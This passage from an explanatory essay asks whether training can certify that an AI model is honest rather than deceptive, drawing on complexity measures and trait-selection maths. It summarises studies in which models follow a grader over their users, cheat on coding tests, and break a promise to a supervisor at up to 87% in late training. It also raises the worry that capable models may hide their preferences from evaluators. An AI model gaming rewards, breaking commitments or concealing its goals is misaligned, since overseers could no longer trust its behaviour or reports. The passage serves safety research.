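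Belrose and Pope are persuasive about raw counts, but their best evidence, that networks generalise, concerns average performance. Of the 268 million functions that fit the flood records, one, the honest function, is right everywhere, and 28 are wrong exactly once. A network that computes one of those 28 has generalised very well, but if its one error is on the day of the flood, it is a deceptive hypothesis. A preference for simple functions gives only limited protection, because specifying which of the 28 situations is the exception takes only about 5 bits. If the instruction "except here" takes another 10 bits, the 28 functions together have about a thousandth of the honest function's weight.

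### Estimating the complexity of a trained network

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier, 2018) compares several ways to estimate description length for larger networks, using 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Sending only the correct labels, not the images, takes about 199,000 bits without a network. Sending a trained network's parameters in full takes more than 8 million bits, so it doesn't compress the labels. A better method is for the sender and receiver to train identical networks as they go. Each new label then takes fewer bits the higher the probability the current network assigns to it, and the total came to about 4,100 bits.

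Both figures are upper bounds, and they differ by a factor of about 2,000. The better method also gives an upper bound on the complexity of the trained network. Anyone who has the data, the training code and the random seed can reproduce every parameter by running the training again, so a network with a billion parameters may have a much shorter description than its size suggests. This bound applies whether the network is honest or deceptive. As with compression software, none of these estimates gives a lower bound.

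Another quantity, the local learning coefficient, measures how precisely the parameters must be set. If the share of nearby settings that score within ε of the trained network shrinks roughly like ε^λ, then λ is the coefficient, and each halving of the tolerance costs about λ bits of precision. In the theory behind it, an idealised Bayesian learner with n cases prefers the solution with the smaller value of

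n × (average loss) + λ ln n.

Suppose a crude solution has a λ of 20, and a better one has a λ of 30 and an average loss 0.01 lower. The learner stays with the crude solution until it has seen about 9,100 cases, then switches to the better one.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports steps of this kind in an agent that learns to find cheese in a grid. In about a third of the episodes, the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the other episodes it could be anywhere in the grid. The agent first moved up or left at random, then headed reliably for the top-left region, and finally went straight to the cheese. Its regret, the reward it lost compared with the best policy, fell in steps while its estimated complexity rose in steps.

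Here the simpler policy was the wrong one, and training replaced it because some episodes exposed its mistakes. A deceptive network makes no mistakes before its trigger. Parameters that matter only after the trigger don't affect the training score, so they add nothing to the coefficient, which can be the same for an honest network and a deceptive one. The coefficient also describes only the region around one trained network, while a certificate would have to cover every other network that training might have produced. One commenter on Demski's prospectus found the mathematics of training "frightening" for a related reason. Theorists like to prove that a network has many equally good solutions. This is reassuring about the network's score, but the more solutions there are, the more likely it is that some are deceptive.

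### What a model does when its grader disagrees

Researchers can also test directly for models that do well in training for the wrong reason. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's answers. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that does what its developers intend behaves identically to one that does whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Researchers can't tell the two apart by score, just as they can't tell an honest predictor from a wrapped copy using ten years of river records.

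Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what the model believes. They train one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, stating that the grader prefers one style of code and the users prefer another. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the first copy uses its grader's preferred style 80% of the time and the second uses that same style 30% of the time, the gap of 50 percentage points measures how far the model follows the grader over the users. The documents must state conflicting preferences because, in earlier trials that stated only one, models inferred that everyone else shared it.

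To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one each to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership, and tried to recover each target. The method recovered all three on short programming tasks. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader, which they attribute to weak training of that model.

The researchers then examined four stages of a single training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The model's tendency to follow the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, rose during the run, while its behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The rise was clear on some sets and doubtful on others. In a further test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model received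 documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty, while the other copy received documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

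The change of belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early stage and multiplied them by 68 at the late stage. Models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests also followed the grader more than the original models did. The average gap on one feature of coding style rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

This is good evidence that training can select a strategy that matches the intended one only when the grader rewards the intended behavior. But the evidence comes from one run and mostly from short tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. O3's training may have been unusual, or the documents may not have had their intended effect on Olmo 3. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts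 to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret.

A large gap can reveal a problem, but the model may still have one if the gap is small, because the method tests only the conflicts that someone has thought to write documents about. A model with some other trigger would pass. Højmark and colleagues also worry that more capable models may notice that someone has altered their beliefs and hide their preferences.

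### Which strategies training spreads

Finding a trait in a trained model leaves open why training spread it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows a tool from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. In the simplest case, training makes each kind of answer more or less common in proportion to its reward w. Let z be 1 for answers with a certain trait and 0 for the others. The share of answers with the trait then changes by

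Cov(w, z) / (average w),

where the covariance, Cov, is positive if answers with the trait tend to earn more. (The full equation has another term, for changes in the trait that don't come from this selection.) Suppose 20% of answers show signs of thinking about the grader and earn 0.8 on average, while the rest earn 0.7. The covariance is 0.016 and the average reward is 0.72, so the share rises by 2.2 points in one round.

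A trait can spread this way even if it doesn't affect the reward. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, the reward depended only on a hidden measure of quality. A trait that the reward ignored still became more common when it was positively correlated with quality, and rarer when the correlation was negative. If two kinds of answer receive exactly the same reward, the covariance is zero and selection favours neither. The same is true of deceptive and honest models before the trigger appears, unless deception is correlated with something that does affect the reward, such as skill.

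Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, that expresses the pressures on a trait as measurable quantities. Such measurements could test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative. One is that more varied training makes models more likely to try to please the grader. *Physics of RL* supports this argument with a toy model in which enough variety in training can make pleasing the grader the dominant strategy, however rare it is at the start.

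A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters for description length. Suppose a general strategy of pleasing the grader starts with odds of 2^−30, and a separate trick for each environment starts with odds of 2^−10. Each round of training takes place in one environment and doubles the odds of every strategy that works there. After 60 rounds in a single environment, the odds of both the general strategy and that environment's trick have doubled 60 times, so the trick is still ahead by 20 bits. If the 60 rounds are spread evenly over ten environments, each trick's odds double only 6 times and reach 2^−4, while the general strategy's odds double every round and reach 2^30.

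Under the universal prior, if two hypotheses fit the data equally well and one starts with a 20-bit disadvantage, that disadvantage never changes. In this example, training reverses it, even though both strategies succeed in every environment where they apply. So even proof that a network is initially biased toward one strategy would not show which strategy training produces.

Training in varied environments doesn't determine whether a model becomes honest or deceptive either, because doing what the developers intend also works in every environment with a sound grader. Trait Selection Decomposition could help developers find out whether a particular training process is spreading honesty or deception, if they can recognise the trait in the model's answers. They are unlikely to sample enough answers to find a strategy that appears in only one in a billion.
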